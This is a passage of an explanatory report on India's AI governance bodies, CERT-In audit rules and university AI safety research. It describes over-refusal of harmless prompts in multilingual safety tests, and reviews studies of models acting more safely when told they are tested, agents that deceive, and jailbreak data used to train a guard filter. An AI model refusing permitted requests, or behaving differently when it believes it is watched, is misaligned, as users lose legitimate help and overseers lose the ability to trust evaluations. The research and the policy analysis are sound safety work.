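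| Industry | None named | Nasscom (software companies), Data Security Council of India, Manufacturers' Association for Information Technology |
| Academics | None named | Balaraman Ravindran, IIT Madras; Rajat Moona, director of IIT Gandhinagar |

Ravindran has the clearest expertise in AI safety among the named members. He is a machine-learning researcher who heads the Centre for Responsible AI at IIT Madras. Moona is a computer scientist who used to run C-DAC, the government's advanced computing centre. The Data Security Council has expertise in cybersecurity, and the principal scientific adviser can call on scientists elsewhere. None of the named members is known mainly for work on alignment or dangerous-capability testing. TPEC may have other members who are, since Nadkarni does not claim to list them all.

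S. Krishnan, the secretary of MeitY, chairs the expert committee and convenes the separate body of ministers and senior officials. This gives the experts a short route to a decision, but a warning the ministry finds inconvenient has to pass through its own top civil servant. The committee's industry members represent companies that sell or use AI, and the members Nadkarni names do not include a civil-society group.

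AIGEG has a wide remit but weak powers over others. Rediff's *India Forms AI Governance Body to Steer National Strategy* (2026) lists tasks that include studying emerging risks and gaps in the law, issuing guidelines to hold companies to local law, and developing India's position in international talks. The terms of reference that Rediff describes mention no fines and no authority to stop a company from releasing a model. AIGEG is supposed to coordinate with regulators, but Nadkarni notes that the central bank, the securities, telecoms and competition regulators, and the Data Protection Board have no seats on it.

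The drafting committee had proposed an "AI Governance Group". Following a recommendation in its annual Economic Survey, the government added "Economic" to the name and gave the group a large amount of work on jobs. AIGEG must predict which jobs AI will affect and plan for workers who lose their jobs. It will also sort uses of AI into "deploy", "pilot" and "defer", based on the availability of data and skills, the state of the law, and whether the labour market can adjust. Safety test results are not among the criteria, so a dangerous system with good data and few effects on employment could qualify for deployment, unless officials treat a missing safety rule as a gap in the law.

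No minutes, roadmap or list of classified uses from AIGEG appears to be public, nor does any advice from TPEC. Mint reviewed the guidelines a year after their release and counted the creation of the two bodies as progress. They have considerable work ahead, since ministries had submitted about 762 suggestions for using AI by July 2026, according to Nadkarni's August column.

### CERT-In's audit guidelines

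CERT-In has gone into more technical detail than either body. On 4 November 2026 it published 107 pages of guidelines, prepared by one of its working groups, for auditing the security of AI systems. They cover systems that organisations in India build, buy or run, and foreign services that handle Indian data or have Indian users.

According to *CERT-In's AI Security Auditing Guidelines* (The Legal 500, 2026), an audit starts with a risk rating. The organisation scores each system from one to four on eight factors, such as the seriousness of possible harm, the system's autonomy, the number of people affected and whether the damage can be reversed. It must score the system as if there were no safeguards. The result places the system in one of four tiers.

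| Tier | Main checks |
|---|---|
| Low | Self-assessment or basic internal review |
| Moderate | Independent audit at least once a year |
| High | Independent audit, security testing and a fuller assessment of risks and effects |
| Critical | Independent audit, continuous monitoring and yearly red-teaming |

Some features put a system in a higher tier regardless of its score. One is that its operators cannot reliably stop it, reverse its actions or put it into a safe state. This treatment of loss of control is easier to apply than the wording of the 2025 guidelines, because an auditor can ask to see the system shut down. However, a system might stop on command during an audit and behave differently in use.

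A full audit covers nine areas, including governance, data, bias, security, human oversight and suppliers. None is devoted to testing whether a model could help someone make a weapon. Hindustan Times' *Cert-In issues AI security audit guidelines, sets 4-tier risk framework* reports that an organisation must keep an inventory of the models, data, prompts and tools behind each system in use. If auditors find two or more critical problems, the organisation needs another audit within three months.

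Only firms that CERT-In has "empanelled", or approved, may carry out the independent audits. The Press Information Bureau put their number at 231 in January 2026. In The Quint's *CERT-In's AI Audit Rules Need Teeth*, cybersecurity specialist Subimal Bhattacharjee writes that the government counted 237 by March. He points out that CERT-In has not said how many of them are competent to audit AI. A firm that is good at breaking into networks may have nobody who can judge whether a lending model is fair, which takes statisticians and people who know the industry. The number of approved firms that can audit AI is therefore at most 237, and could be far smaller.

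The legal force of the guidelines is also doubtful. CERT-In did not cite a legal power, set a start date or specify penalties. Mint's *Centre issues transparency, safety guidelines for AI* reports that the guidelines bind the empanelled auditors but not the companies that build AI. Jibu Elias, who leads the Mozilla Foundation's responsible computing work in India, told Mint that non-binding guidelines usually have little effect on industry.

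Bhattacharjee considers the design sound but sees a weakness in the ratings. An auditor can overrule a company's rating, but a company that rates its own system "low" may never be audited. He suggests that government buyers demand an audit certificate for every system rated moderate or above. That would fit a plan Vaishnaw announced in October, under which only approved companies could bid for government AI projects.

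### Incident reports and the missing database

Organisations must report certain cyber incidents to CERT-In within six hours and keep security logs for 180 days. The Indian Express explains in *CERT-In sets six-hour reporting deadline for AI security incidents* that the reporting duty dates from directions the agency issued in 2022, and that the new guidelines apply it to AI systems.

Compliance has been poor where it could be measured. Bhattacharjee cites replies to freedom-of-information requests from early 2023, when the rule was less than a year old, showing that only 15 entities had reported incidents on time. The government exempted CERT-In from the freedom-of-information law that November, so outsiders can no longer easily check compliance. The time allowed for reporting also starts only when an organisation notices the problem, which the victims in the October cases had failed to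 do. CERT-In learned of those cases because the developers chose to report them.

The 2025 guidelines proposed a broader system, a national database of AI incidents with local reporting. Their action plan scheduled the groundwork for the short term and a working database for the medium term. There is no sign that the database is operating. When journalists asked MeitY sources in September 2026 about reporting incidents that involve AI agents, the sources pointed to the existing duty to report cyber incidents and said they were tightening it.

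A cyber incident register cannot substitute for the proposed database because, as Bhattacharjee notes, an ordinary AI error is not automatically reportable to CERT-In. A hospital whose translation tool gave a patient the wrong instructions might have nothing to report, because nobody attacked the tool. Without a record of such cases, officials who want to rank AI harms in India have to rely on news stories and complaints.

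### From guidelines towards a law

Until recently the government did not want a separate AI law. Krishnan said in December 2025 that MeitY had no plans for one, but on 9 July 2026 he said the ministry would begin consultations and start drafting one. Nadkarni took this as a sign that officials doubted whether existing law was adequate.

One of the difficulties came up in parliament that summer, when Manish Tewari, an opposition member, asked whether chatbots count as "intermediaries", which have some protection from liability for what their users post. Prasada replied that it depended on the service and on what the AI system did. That reply leaves a developer and an injured user to argue in court over whether a chatbot's answer is the company's own speech.

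Vaishnaw promised on 8 October to publish a consultation paper within a month. It would cover safety, humanity, skills, inclusion and the reduction of harm, according to Hindustan Times' *India to release AI regulation consultation paper within a month*. He also said that "a bulk of these regulations will have to be undertaken by the industry," Aryan reports in *Govt to release draft AI regulation paper within 30 days*.

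On 23 October he said that AI's risks had crossed a "threshold" that required legislation, and that the consultation paper would appear "in coming weeks". He wanted people to keep control of AI agents and to have a way to stop systems that get out of control. Hindustan Times' *Govt to issue consultation paper on a new AI law* notes that he did not say who would operate such a mechanism, which regulator would enforce the law or when a bill might reach parliament. In early November, when the proposed law still had no published text, an official told Mint that the ministry was still in talks with industry.

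People outside government disagree about whether a single law is the right tool. NDTV's legal analysis *India Needs Sector-Specific AI Rules, Not Omnibus Law* argues for common principles with separate rules for each industry, because a wrong medical recommendation and a wrong credit score do different kinds of damage. This approach would use health and banking regulators' existing knowledge, but it would work less well for a general-purpose model whose dangerous abilities aren't specific to any industry. A banking regulator has no reason to test a model's knowledge of pathogens, so another body would need the responsibility and staff to do it.

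### Policy research outside government

Several Indian groups study AI policy, but few work on advanced AI. The groups vary in their distance from the government. iSPIRT, a technology think tank, worked with MeitY on a framework for data and AI, which they released on 30 October 2026. Digital Futures Lab shares an IndiaAI Mission grant for work on gender bias. The Software Freedom Law Centre is more of an opponent, and warned that MeitY's proposed changes to the labelling rules could lead to censorship on an unprecedented scale. University law centres, such as the Centre for Communication Governance at National Law University Delhi, work mainly on privacy, online speech and cybersecurity.

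At least two organisations have clearly published on advanced AI, the Carnegie Endowment and the Strategic Foresight Group. The Carnegie Endowment, whose Indian centre is Carnegie India in New Delhi, has analysed the network of safety institutes and interviewed Ravindran about frontier risks. NatStrat, a centre for strategic studies, is involved less directly. It supported the Strategic Foresight Group's report, and its convenor, the former ambassador Pankaj Saran, wrote the foreword. Individual researchers at other organisations may also write on the subject, even if their organisation has no programme on it.

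It is hard to establish how many people these groups employ on AI or how that work is funded. The Strategic Foresight Group's report has three authors, which gives some idea of the scale. A team of that size can write a good policy paper but cannot also test models to check the paper's claims.

The report makes the most detailed case among these publications for Indian work on catastrophic risk. Waslekar and colleagues argue that AI could let terrorists attack India with engineered pathogens without crossing a border. They want the National Security Council to run exercises on bioweapons, cyberattacks and military escalation, and to have a unit that monitors extreme AI threats. They would also require a national security impact report for every model developed in India or imported.

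The monitoring unit is the more practical idea because it could begin with a few analysts and the council's secretariat already has a seat on AIGEG. A report on every imported model would be unworkable without a threshold, since developers release new open-weight models constantly and India has few people who could assess them. The legal advice also needs checking, because the authors propose amending a "Digital India Act (2025)", while Aryan describes the Information Technology Act of 2000 and its rules as the law that covers most AI services.

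### The autumn 2026 debate over slowing AI

In September 2026, researchers at leading American AI companies warned publicly that their technology could have catastrophic consequences, and calls for a slowdown grew. On 21 September, unnamed MeitY sources told the Press Trust of India that Indian researchers had no reason to stop because the country was not working on frontier models (*No reason for India to slow AI push, focus is on applications*, Business Standard, 2026). They said India mainly wants applications and models that serve its own people.

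This is a reasonable answer to a narrow question, since pausing work on a crop-advice model in Marathi would not make an American frontier model safer. But the answer does not address India's exposure to models built elsewhere, which the October disclosures showed to be real. The sources said the government was concerned about safety, but they argued for continuing based on India's place in the industry and did not mention any model tests or advice from TPEC.

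Two weeks later, after President Trump and several technology companies signed a voluntary safety accord at the White House, industry experts called for an Indian framework suited to the country's languages, scale and focus on applications. In Deccan Chronicle's *India Should Build Own AI Safety Framework, Not Copy US Pact* (2026), they wanted the framework to address deepfakes and cyberattacks, but disagreed about whether voluntary promises would be enough. Their case drew on knowledge of the Indian market. It did not conflict with the ministry's position, because a country can regulate AI without pausing its own research, and Vaishnaw was already preparing to regulate it that way.

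Neither side publicly relied on Indian tests of frontier models. Nor did Waslekar and colleagues in January, when they supported their warnings with open letters from foreign scientists and employees of AI companies. Such letters show that informed people are worried, but a minister cannot learn from them how a particular model behaves in Hindi or how easily it could get into an Indian bank's systems.

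The Indian Express attributes the government's move towards a law to convincing deepfakes, anxiety about AI agents and cybersecurity risks. CERT-In published its advisory on the agents a week after Vaishnaw promised the consultation paper, so the advisory did not prompt the promise, though officials may already have known of the cases. Krishnan also hinted at the reasons for the move on 8 October, at the launch of a World Bank report that advised poorer countries to rely first on voluntary standards and existing law. He said that times had changed since the report was written and that "the existential risks are laid out far more explicitly". He did not say whose assessment of those risks the ministry was using.

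## AI safety research at Indian universities

Several Indian universities do some AI safety research in the narrow sense, but the common claim that Indian institutes have no group dedicated mainly to it is true. A check of groups' websites, staff lists and recent papers, completed at the end of November 2026, found no university centre devoted to alignment, human oversight of AI or dangerous-capability testing. It found one research group that lists alignment among its subjects, a few relevant projects at a centre for responsible AI, and a paper on how models change their behaviour when told of a safety test. The check did not include interviews or cover every department, so it may have missed individual professors and their students.

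### The research groups

The last column of the table includes research whose methods apply to advanced AI, even if the researchers had another use in mind. A dash marks an unconfirmed entry and does not mean zero.

| Group | People on record | Funders on record | Work closest to the narrow sense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centre for Responsible AI (CeRAI), IIT Madras | Five faculty members, one doctoral student (April 2024) | Google, Ericsson | Deception by AI agents, safe reinforcement learning |
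| AI4Bharat, IIT Madras | – | – | Safety tests in Indian languages |
| Precog, IIIT Hyderabad | Led by Ponnurangam Kumaraguru | – | Interpretability, robustness, alignment, machine unlearning |
| IIT Jodhpur | Mayank Vatsa and colleagues | IndiaAI Mission | Machine unlearning |
| Centre for Society and Policy, Indian Institute of Science (IISc) | Three authors of a 2026 policy brief | Amazon Web Services, IISc | None found |
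| Ashoka University | Three faculty advisers, two students | – | None found |
| BITS Pilani | Nine authors of one paper, apparently five of them students | – | Models' reactions to being tested |
| Centre for Applied and Responsible AI, RV University | At least seven members, two of them based abroad | – | None found |

CeRAI has the most detailed public record. It opened in May 2023 with $1 million from Google, according to The Times of India's *IIT Madras opens 'Centre for Responsible AI', Google joins onboard as member* (2023). That was about ₹8 crore, or roughly two-fifths of what the government set aside over five years for its whole Safe and Trusted AI pillar. Ericsson (2023), the Swedish telecoms equipment maker, signed up for five years that September.

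The centre does research and also advises governments. DT Next's *IIT-Madras CeRAI's role invaluable in India AI Impact Summit* describes it as a "knowledge partner" of the February 2026 summit. According to the Carnegie Endowment, the centre's head, Balaraman Ravindran, has since joined the UN's scientific panel on AI.

The centre's profile of him, CeRAI's *Balaraman Ravindran*, lists 30 publications from 2024 to 2026. Only 11 are peer-reviewed papers. The rest are seven reports, three official documents such as the national AI guidelines, and nine newspaper articles or interviews. Four of the 11 papers concern bias or fairness, two concern the explanations that AI systems give for their answers, and one is about recognising emotions in conversation. The other four are closer to safety in the narrow sense:

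- *Deception in Reinforced Autonomous Agents* studies AI agents that mislead others in a legislative setting. It appeared in 2025 at ACL, a leading conference on language technology.
- *SafeMIL* trains a system to behave safely by imitation, using recordings that include behaviour to avoid.
- *Know your Trajectory* analyses the most important sequences of actions a system takes, to help people decide whether to trust it in use.
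- *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* examines flaws that arise when one language model grades another's text against a rubric.

The deception paper is most clearly about a risk from advanced AI. *SafeMIL* and *Know your Trajectory* deal with systems that learn to act, such as controllers, and their methods may or may not carry over to language models. CeRAI also has a project on controlling spacecraft in orbit. The work on grading matters because many safety tests, including those described below, use a language model to score answers.

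The research centre CeRAI groups different kinds of work under the heading *Safe-Ai*. The projects and courses listed there include a study of fairness in model editing and one on human supervision of reinforcement learning.

Precog at IIIT Hyderabad is a general research group with a safety programme, and it is the strongest evidence that India has a safety group. In June 2026 it sorted its projects under labels that included interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model), robustness and alignment. Its researchers have published on machine unlearning in ICML and TMLR, a leading machine-learning conference and journal. Precog also works on graphs, language processing, AI for mathematics and forecasts of sunlight, and the size of its safety programme is hard to judge from the project labels.

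Precog and CeRAI also share people. CeRAI lists Kumaraguru among its Associate Fellows, and he and Ravindran co-wrote a paper on legal bias. Adding up the two groups' members to count India's safety researchers could therefore count the same people twice.

The other university efforts are smaller or further from advanced AI. *Developing AI Safety Benchmarks and Databases in the Indian Context*, a final-year project by Basotia and Kashyap at Ashoka, collected cases of AI harm in Indian schools and lending. The Centre for Society and Policy (2026) studied India's AI infrastructure. RV University in Bengaluru offers internships and mentoring in "ethical and applied AI". IIT Jodhpur's only recorded safety projects are funded by two government grants, for deepfake detection and machine unlearning.

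Indian universities do some work on alignment and interpretability and a little on oversight. We found no university work on dangerous-capability testing. A laboratory might keep its test results private, but it would still need staff and funding, and no Indian university appears to have announced either for such tests.

### How safety training can fail outside English

A language model first learns from a huge collection of text. Developers then train it to refuse harmful requests by showing it examples of good and bad answers and rewarding the good ones. Most of the text in both stages is in English. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (Garg, Mitra and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey that found the English share often exceeds 90 per cent.

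Developers rely on safety training to carry over from one language to another. A model that has learned to refuse a request in English should also refuse it in Kannada if its internal representations of the two sentences are similar. This works less well in a language with little training data. The model may be able to answer a Kannada request but not recognise it as the kind it learned to refuse. It may also refuse a harmless question because a few words resemble a dangerous one.

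Better translation would not solve all of this, because some harms barely appear in English training data. *IndicGuard* (Bramhecha, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) points to caste-based abuse and incitement between religious communities. Fraud is another example. Shaastra's *Marking benchmarks* (2026) asks whether models built in the West can spot scams involving Aadhaar, India's national identity number, or the one-time passwords that protect phone payments. A model could translate such a message perfectly without recognising the scam.

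Mixed-language text adds further problems. Many Indians switch between Hindi and English within a sentence and type Hindi in the Latin alphabet, where one word can have several spellings. A request might have Hindi grammar and one dangerous English noun. Most of its words would be unfamiliar to a filter trained on English, and a filter trained on Hindi in its own script may not recognise the spelling. Garg and colleagues cite 2025 experiments in which models handled the same content differently when it was written in a mix of languages.

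Pattnayak and Chowdhuri (2026) note in *IndicSafe* that Indian languages have less high-quality digital text than their hundreds of millions of speakers would suggest. They also tested whether safety failures could occur because models cannot read some of the scripts. Two multilingual tokenizers, which split text into pieces, recognised every piece in a sample of 5,000 prompts, so missing characters are an unlikely cause. However, neither tokenizer belonged to the models they were testing.

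### IndicSafe: the same question in 12 languages

Pattnayak and Chowdhuri studied whether a model's safety depends on the language of the question. Their team wrote 500 English prompts about subjects such as caste, religion, health and politics, including 125 harmless questions and 45 deliberately ambiguous ones. Native speakers translated all 500 into 12 languages, including Hindi, Tamil, Odia, Urdu and Nepali, for a total of 6,000.

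Ten models answered every prompt, giving 60,000 answers. GPT-4o labelled each answer safe, unsafe, a refusal or ambiguous. Bilingual annotators checked 3,000 of the labels. Their agreement with GPT-4o was 0.64 on Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

GPT-4o labelled 50.5 per cent of the answers safe, 18.7 per cent unsafe and 12.4 per cent ambiguous, and classed the remaining 18.4 per cent as refusals. The unsafe share ranged from 1 per cent for xAI's Grok-3 to almost 50 per cent for Qwen 1.5, a small Chinese model. Some models were also too cautious. For example, a small model from the French company Mistral refused 61.6 per cent of harmless questions in Punjabi. Results were generally better in Hindi and Marathi than in Odia, Kannada and Punjabi.

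Pattnayak and Chowdhuri found that a model received the same label in all 12 languages for only 12.8 per cent of prompts. This headline figure probably overstates the inconsistency. The judge often disagreed with the human annotators, so part of the apparent inconsistency comes from the scoring. If a model behaved identically in every language and the judge mislabelled one answer in ten at random, all 12 labels would be correct only about 28 per cent of the time (0.9^12). A less strict consistency measure in the same study ranges from 58 per cent for the Mistral model to 85 per cent for Grok-3.

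The test also mixes up safety with language ability. A quarter of the prompts were harmless, yet Qwen 1.5 gave safe answers to fewer than 5 per cent of all prompts, so it must have failed on most of the harmless ones too. This suggests that it could not write the languages well. The limit of 200 tokens (pieces of text) per answer may have added to the problem. Models often split words in less common scripts into more tokens, so the limit could cut off an Odia answer sooner than a Hindi one. The annotators' guidelines counted incomplete answers as ambiguous.

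The study covers only single questions, and none of the ten models is among today's leading ones. It gives good evidence that developers should test each language separately, but an Indian hospital could not use it to judge how safe a current model is in Odia.

### Evaluation Awareness Beyond English: models that know about the test

Garg and colleagues at the Birla Institute of Technology and Science (BITS) in Pilani carried out what they believe is the first study of evaluation awareness in Indian languages. Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested. It worries alignment researchers because a dangerous model could pass a test by behaving more safely during it than in normal use.

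They took 199 harmful and 200 harmless prompts from a public collection by AI4Bharat, in English, Hindi, Bengali, Tamil, Telugu and Kannada. They used each version five times, once with no note about monitoring and four times with a different note each time. The notes ranged from a statement that the company logs answers for service improvement to an announcement of a formal safety test. Google's Gemma 3, two Chinese Qwen models and the Indian company Sarvam's Sarvam-M answered every prompt, giving 47,880 answers in total.

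A language model labelled each answer as refusing, complying or unusable, without seeing the note, the name of the model that wrote the answer or a language label. A second model agreed closely with it on a sample of 7,200 answers (kappa 0.88). Native speakers checked 320 labels in each Indian language, and agreement was high except in Telugu, where kappa was 0.56.

The table shows how much each note raised the refusal rate, in percentage points, averaged over all the models and languages.

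| Note added to the prompt | Harmful requests | Harmless requests |
|---|---|---|
| The company logs answers to improve its service | +2.5 | +0.4 |
| An AI safety team reviews the logged answers | +7.1 | +1.8 |
| A tag, written like computer settings, gives the details of a formal safety test | +9.0 | +3.0 |
| This is a formal safety test that a red team will score | +13.8 | +3.9 |

Telling the models that they were being formally tested made every model refuse more harmful requests in every language. Refusal rates rose by an average of 14.4 percentage points in the Indian languages and 10.6 in English. This brought the Indian languages level with English, which implies that they lagged by about four points when the models were not told. Results varied widely around these averages. Gemma, for example, already refused more than 91 per cent of harmful requests in Telugu and Kannada without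 being told of a test.

The extra caution raised the refusal rate for harmless requests in the Indian languages from 6.9 to 11.3 per cent, while the rate in English rose by only about one percentage point.

Garg and colleagues told the models about the test, so their results show how models respond to that information, but not how often they would recognize a real evaluation on their own. The notes may also work partly as instructions. According to the second note, the safety team checks answers for compliance with usage policies, which could prompt a model to follow those policies even if it doesn't recognize that it is being tested.

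The study has other limits. The models were fairly small, and the researchers switched off step-by-step reasoning in the two that offered it. Claude Opus translated the harmful prompts, and native speakers checked only a few of the translations. The label reviewers could see the judge's answer, which may have made them more likely to agree with it.

Despite these limits, the study is among the clearest examples of safety research in the narrow sense from an Indian university. It addresses a problem that also concerns the leading AI laboratories and needed no special access to their models.

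### IndicGuard: building a filter for ten languages

A guard model is a separate system that reads a user's request and the chatbot's answer and flags anything unsafe. It lets a company add protection without retraining the chatbot. Bramhecha and colleagues at L3Cube-Labs in Pune built one for ten Indian languages and English.

They started from a safety dataset by the chipmaker Nvidia and used Google Translate to extend it to all ten languages. Each language has about 33,400 entries, of which 1,964 form the main test set. The entries cover general harms, harms tied to Indian culture, and jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards). The team then trained a small version of Gemma to label requests and answers as safe or unsafe and to name the type of harm from a list of 23. They trained it on two modest graphics processors, each with under 15 gigabytes of memory.

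Bramhecha and colleagues scored the model by comparing its labels with those in the dataset. They report that it beat CultureGuard, an earlier multilingual guard model, in the languages they evaluated. It also flagged none of the harmless but sensitive-sounding requests in XSTest, a standard test, and worked on six Indian languages it wasn't trained on, including Dogri and Konkani.

The paper's main weakness is its data. It criticises safety systems that rely on translated English examples, but most of its own examples are translations. The test set came from the same process as the training set, so a high score is good evidence that the model can classify more text of that kind, but weaker evidence that it can recognise a threat typed in slang by someone in Lucknow. Bramhecha and colleagues describe mixed-language conversation as one of India's particular difficulties, yet the dataset has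 no separate category for it.

IndicGuard still shows that a small team can build a usable starting point with cheap equipment. Collecting real examples in each language and paying people who know the local context to label them would be the expensive part.

### Has India produced a single AI safety benchmark?

Mayank Vatsa, a senior professor at IIT Jodhpur, told the India Mobile Congress on 7 October 2026 that India "has not been able to produce a single AI safety benchmark till date". Ayush reports that Vatsa also said no scientific models use benchmarks that India has developed independently.

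Taken literally, the first statement is wrong. Indian researchers have published several benchmarks for safety in the broad sense:

- InSaAF (2024), by researchers including Ravindran and Kumaraguru, assesses whether language models are ready for Indian legal work. It judges their safety by both accuracy and fairness, since a model could know the law and still treat people differently by social group.
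- IndiCASA (2025), from IIT Madras and partners, is a dataset of stereotypes and their opposites in Indian contexts, which researchers can use to measure bias.
- *ImplicitBBQ* (2026), from Precog, compares bias when a question names a social group with bias when it only hints at one. In 11 models, hints produced over six times as much bias in the open-weight models when the question lacked the facts needed to answer it. Giving the models worked examples reduced this hidden bias by 84 per cent, but caste bias was still four times as high as any other kind.
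- Basotia and Kashyap's benchmark has about 21,000 question-and-answer pairs on caste, religion and language in Indian classrooms. Some questions lack the facts needed for an answer, so a careful model should decline to choose. The models they tested showed strong caste and religious stereotypes when they had to reason explicitly.

IndicSafe is clearly relevant, but this list leaves it out. Pattnayak and Chowdhuri, who wrote it, work for Oracle in the United States, so Vatsa could fairly say that India did not produce it.

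His statement is more accurate under other meanings of "benchmark".

| Meaning of "AI safety benchmark" | Is Vatsa's statement true? |
|---|---|
| Published by Indian researchers and covering any harm from AI | No |
| Designed to test for dangerous capabilities, deception or loss of control | Probably, since no Indian example turned up |
| Issued by the government as an official test | Apparently, since the IndiaAI Safety Institute has yet to publish one |
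| Used routinely by leading AI companies before they release a model | Probably, though companies do not disclose every test |

The second remark, about which benchmarks the models use, suggests that Vatsa intended the last meaning. Bhatia and Vashistha (2026), in *Can the bot really 'speak your language'?*, explain why companies overlook local benchmarks. Finding and running a suitable test takes time and money, so developers often translate a general one instead. One popular benchmark asks about the First Amendment to the US constitution, even in its Bengali version. Developers would learn more about how well the model serves Bengali speakers by asking about the Indian constitution.

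The second meaning is harder to apply to the BITS study, which Garg and colleagues presented as an experiment. The study measures refusals rather than a model's ability to deceive or cause a catastrophe. However, they released their answers and code, and other researchers could reuse the prompts and notes as a benchmark for evaluation awareness.

According to Shaastra, AI4Bharat is developing a new benchmark suite that tests both the safety and usefulness of models in Indian settings, including the fraud cases mentioned above. Leading companies may ignore it too, unless a large customer or a regulator asks for the results.

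### Why individual papers seldom grow into a research group

Four features of Indian universities make it hard for research groups to keep people long enough to build on one another's work. The evidence is stronger for some of these features than for others.

DT Next calls CeRAI a "virtual" centre. According to CeRAI, its five faculty members in April 2024 held posts in other departments, four in computer science and one in humanities and social sciences. This arrangement brings together people from several subjects at little cost, but when one of them leaves, their department chooses the successor and may prefer someone in another field. None of the groups in the survey appears to have a faculty post reserved for alignment or dangerous-capability testing.

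The centre also depends heavily on its head, Ravindran, who runs a department, a school and another research centre, and advises the government. A second senior professor who worked mainly on safety would make the programme less vulnerable to one person's workload. CeRAI does have other staff, and in April 2026 one of its web pages named 20 people besides Ravindran, without giving their positions.

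Doctoral students usually stay for several years and can pursue a line of research across several papers. CeRAI's April 2024 list included only one doctoral student, along with two recent graduates on fellowships and a postdoctoral researcher. Its professors may supervise more doctoral students through their departments.

Elsewhere, much of the work depends on students who will soon leave. The BITS paper lists nine authors, five of whom have what look like student e-mail addresses. Two students built the Ashoka benchmark, and unless an adviser recruits successors, nobody will update it after they graduate. Supervisors are also scarce. Students need a professor who knows alignment to write a thesis on it, so the shortage limits how many future supervisors India trains.

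Universities and funders often judge researchers by their papers and citations. For example, the government uses citations to help decide who can use its shared computers, according to the Centre for Society and Policy. A senior researcher with at least 150 citations, or an h-index of five (five papers with at least five citations each), automatically qualifies for up to 5,000 processor-hours at the unsubsidised price if the machines are available. Students, early-stage researchers and other faculty need their institution's endorsement.

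The threshold is low and an endorsement may be easy to get, so the rule alone would not stop a safety project, but it favours people with a record in an established subject over newcomers. India also produces many safety articles, few of them highly cited. This pattern would be expected if universities rewarded the number of papers, but it could have other causes.

Safety research can still earn academic credit. Leading conferences accepted the IIT Madras papers on deception and safe imitation, and Precog's unlearning research. Maintaining benchmarks is a bigger problem, because a researcher can publish a new benchmark but seldom gets another paper from rerunning it on newer models.

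**Project-length grants.** The Centre for Society and Policy's AI project ran from November 2024 to December 2025, with support from Amazon Web Services, IISc and other partners. It produced four policy briefs in those fourteen months, but a doctorate takes longer. IndiaAI's call for stress-testing tools offers one year of funding. The planned national institute would follow the same pattern, since the Office of the Principal Scientific Adviser expects universities to join it by taking on projects. A professor with a one-year grant can hire an assistant but cannot guarantee a doctoral student an income for the full length of the degree.

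Ericsson's five-year membership of CeRAI, which runs until September 2028, shows that longer funding is possible. However, the symposium that launched it was about responsible AI in telecoms networks, which is not closely related to catastrophic risk. Funding from AI developers can also create a conflict of interest. In April 2024 CeRAI's advisory board included the director of Google Research India. There is no sign that Google has influenced the centre's findings, but if CeRAI began testing frontier models for dangerous capabilities, it would have to assess Google, one of its funders.

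## Student groups and training programmes in India

A few university courses in India teach AI safety. CeRAI lists one called Responsible & Safe AI Systems, from IIIT Hyderabad and IIT Madras, and a summer school on the same subject from ACM India, part of an international computing society. But most of the recorded training opportunities are short programmes run by students, volunteers or charities.

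The table lists the main ones since 2023. A dash means that no information was found. No completion figures were found for any programme.

| Programme | Dates | Intake | Cost to participants | Reported results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IIT Delhi AI Safety Careers Fellowship | Eight weeks from August 2023 | 24 to 30 expected | Free | – |
| AI Safety Careers Course India, online | 10 June to 31 August 2024 | – | – | – |
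| Summer Pilot Fellowship in alignment research | Two months, launched June 2024 | – | None; fellows received a stipend and housing | – |
| Fundamentals of Safe AI, online | June to mid-August 2025 | Over 100 hoped for | Free | – |
| Second Ooty retreat | 23 to 29 June 2025 | 15 of 25 applicants | About $35 | Two apps and several continuing projects |
| AI Safety and Governance Virtual Event | 4 February 2026 | 107 registered | – | – |

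### The IIT Delhi fellowship and reading meetups

The IIT Delhi fellowship was an introductory reading course open to applications from any student at the institute. According to AISCF IIT Delhi's *IIT Delhi AI Safety Careers Fellowship* (2023), students would read for three to four hours a week and then meet on campus to discuss the texts with a facilitator. The organisers planned three groups of eight to ten people: one for students who had done machine-learning research, one for those with introductory knowledge of the subject and one for beginners. They also promised guest lectures, hackathons, career advice and dinners.

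BlueDot Impact, a British organisation that runs online courses on AI safety, advised the organisers, who used a version of its curriculum. One week covered reward misspecification, where developers reward a system for something other than what they want. Another covered goal misgeneralisation, where a system learns a goal that fits its training but causes the wrong behaviour in new situations. Two weeks covered how people can supervise AI systems whose work they cannot easily check. The syllabus was closer to AI safety in the narrow sense than most research at Indian universities is.

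The organisers moved the first meeting from 16 to 19 August (AISCF IIT Delhi, 2023). In May 2026 their page still showed only that round, with a notice that the deadline had passed. There is no public account of how many students took part or what they did afterwards, and no sign of a second round. The course may still have gone well, as student organisers soon graduate and have little reason to publish a report.

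Basil Labib hosted smaller reading meetups at IIT Delhi. *IIT Delhi AI Safety Reading Meetup #2* consisted of 45 minutes of silent reading and 45 minutes of discussion, with participants voting on which questions to discuss. Nobody had to prepare, which made the meetups less demanding than the fellowship. But places were limited, and people with experience in machine learning had priority.

The event page for the second meetup lists four attendees. Labib's page for the third, *IIT Delhi AI Safety Reading Meetup #3*, lists eight and describes the meetings as weekly. These counts may include people who registered but did not attend. Neither page has a date, but one of the papers proposed for the second meetup came out in July 2023, so that meetup took place then or later. A search found no record of a fourth meetup.

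### Never founded, short-lived or hard to find?

A search by name in 2026 found no student group for AI safety at IIT Bombay, IIT Madras or BITS Pilani. The search did not cover IISc, IIIT Hyderabad, the other IITs, the National Institutes of Technology (NITs) or the law universities, so groups may exist there.

IIT Delhi had at least one student AI safety group, so the claim that Indian institutes have no dedicated AI safety groups is wrong about the past if student groups count. It could be right about the present, since the search found no campus group that was clearly active in 2026. The Delhi groups appear to have been short-lived. At the three campuses where the search found nothing, students may never have founded a group, or may have founded one that left little trace.

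Such groups are easy to miss. The organisers of the IIT Delhi fellowship used a Gmail address, their own phone numbers and pages on outside websites, so someone who checked only the institute's website could have missed the fellowship. Outsiders might find no record of a group that organised its meetings entirely on WhatsApp.

IIT Bombay has had an Artificial Intelligence Student Reading Group, whose acronym, AISRG, could easily be mistaken for that of an AI safety research group. It planned fortnightly online discussions of machine-learning papers and theory in general (AISRG, 2022).

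Students may also find a group in their city. Acharya's *SAGA* introduces an AI safety and alignment group in Ahmedabad that started in mid-June 2026 for researchers, builders, investors and policy specialists in Gujarat.

### Courses outside the campuses

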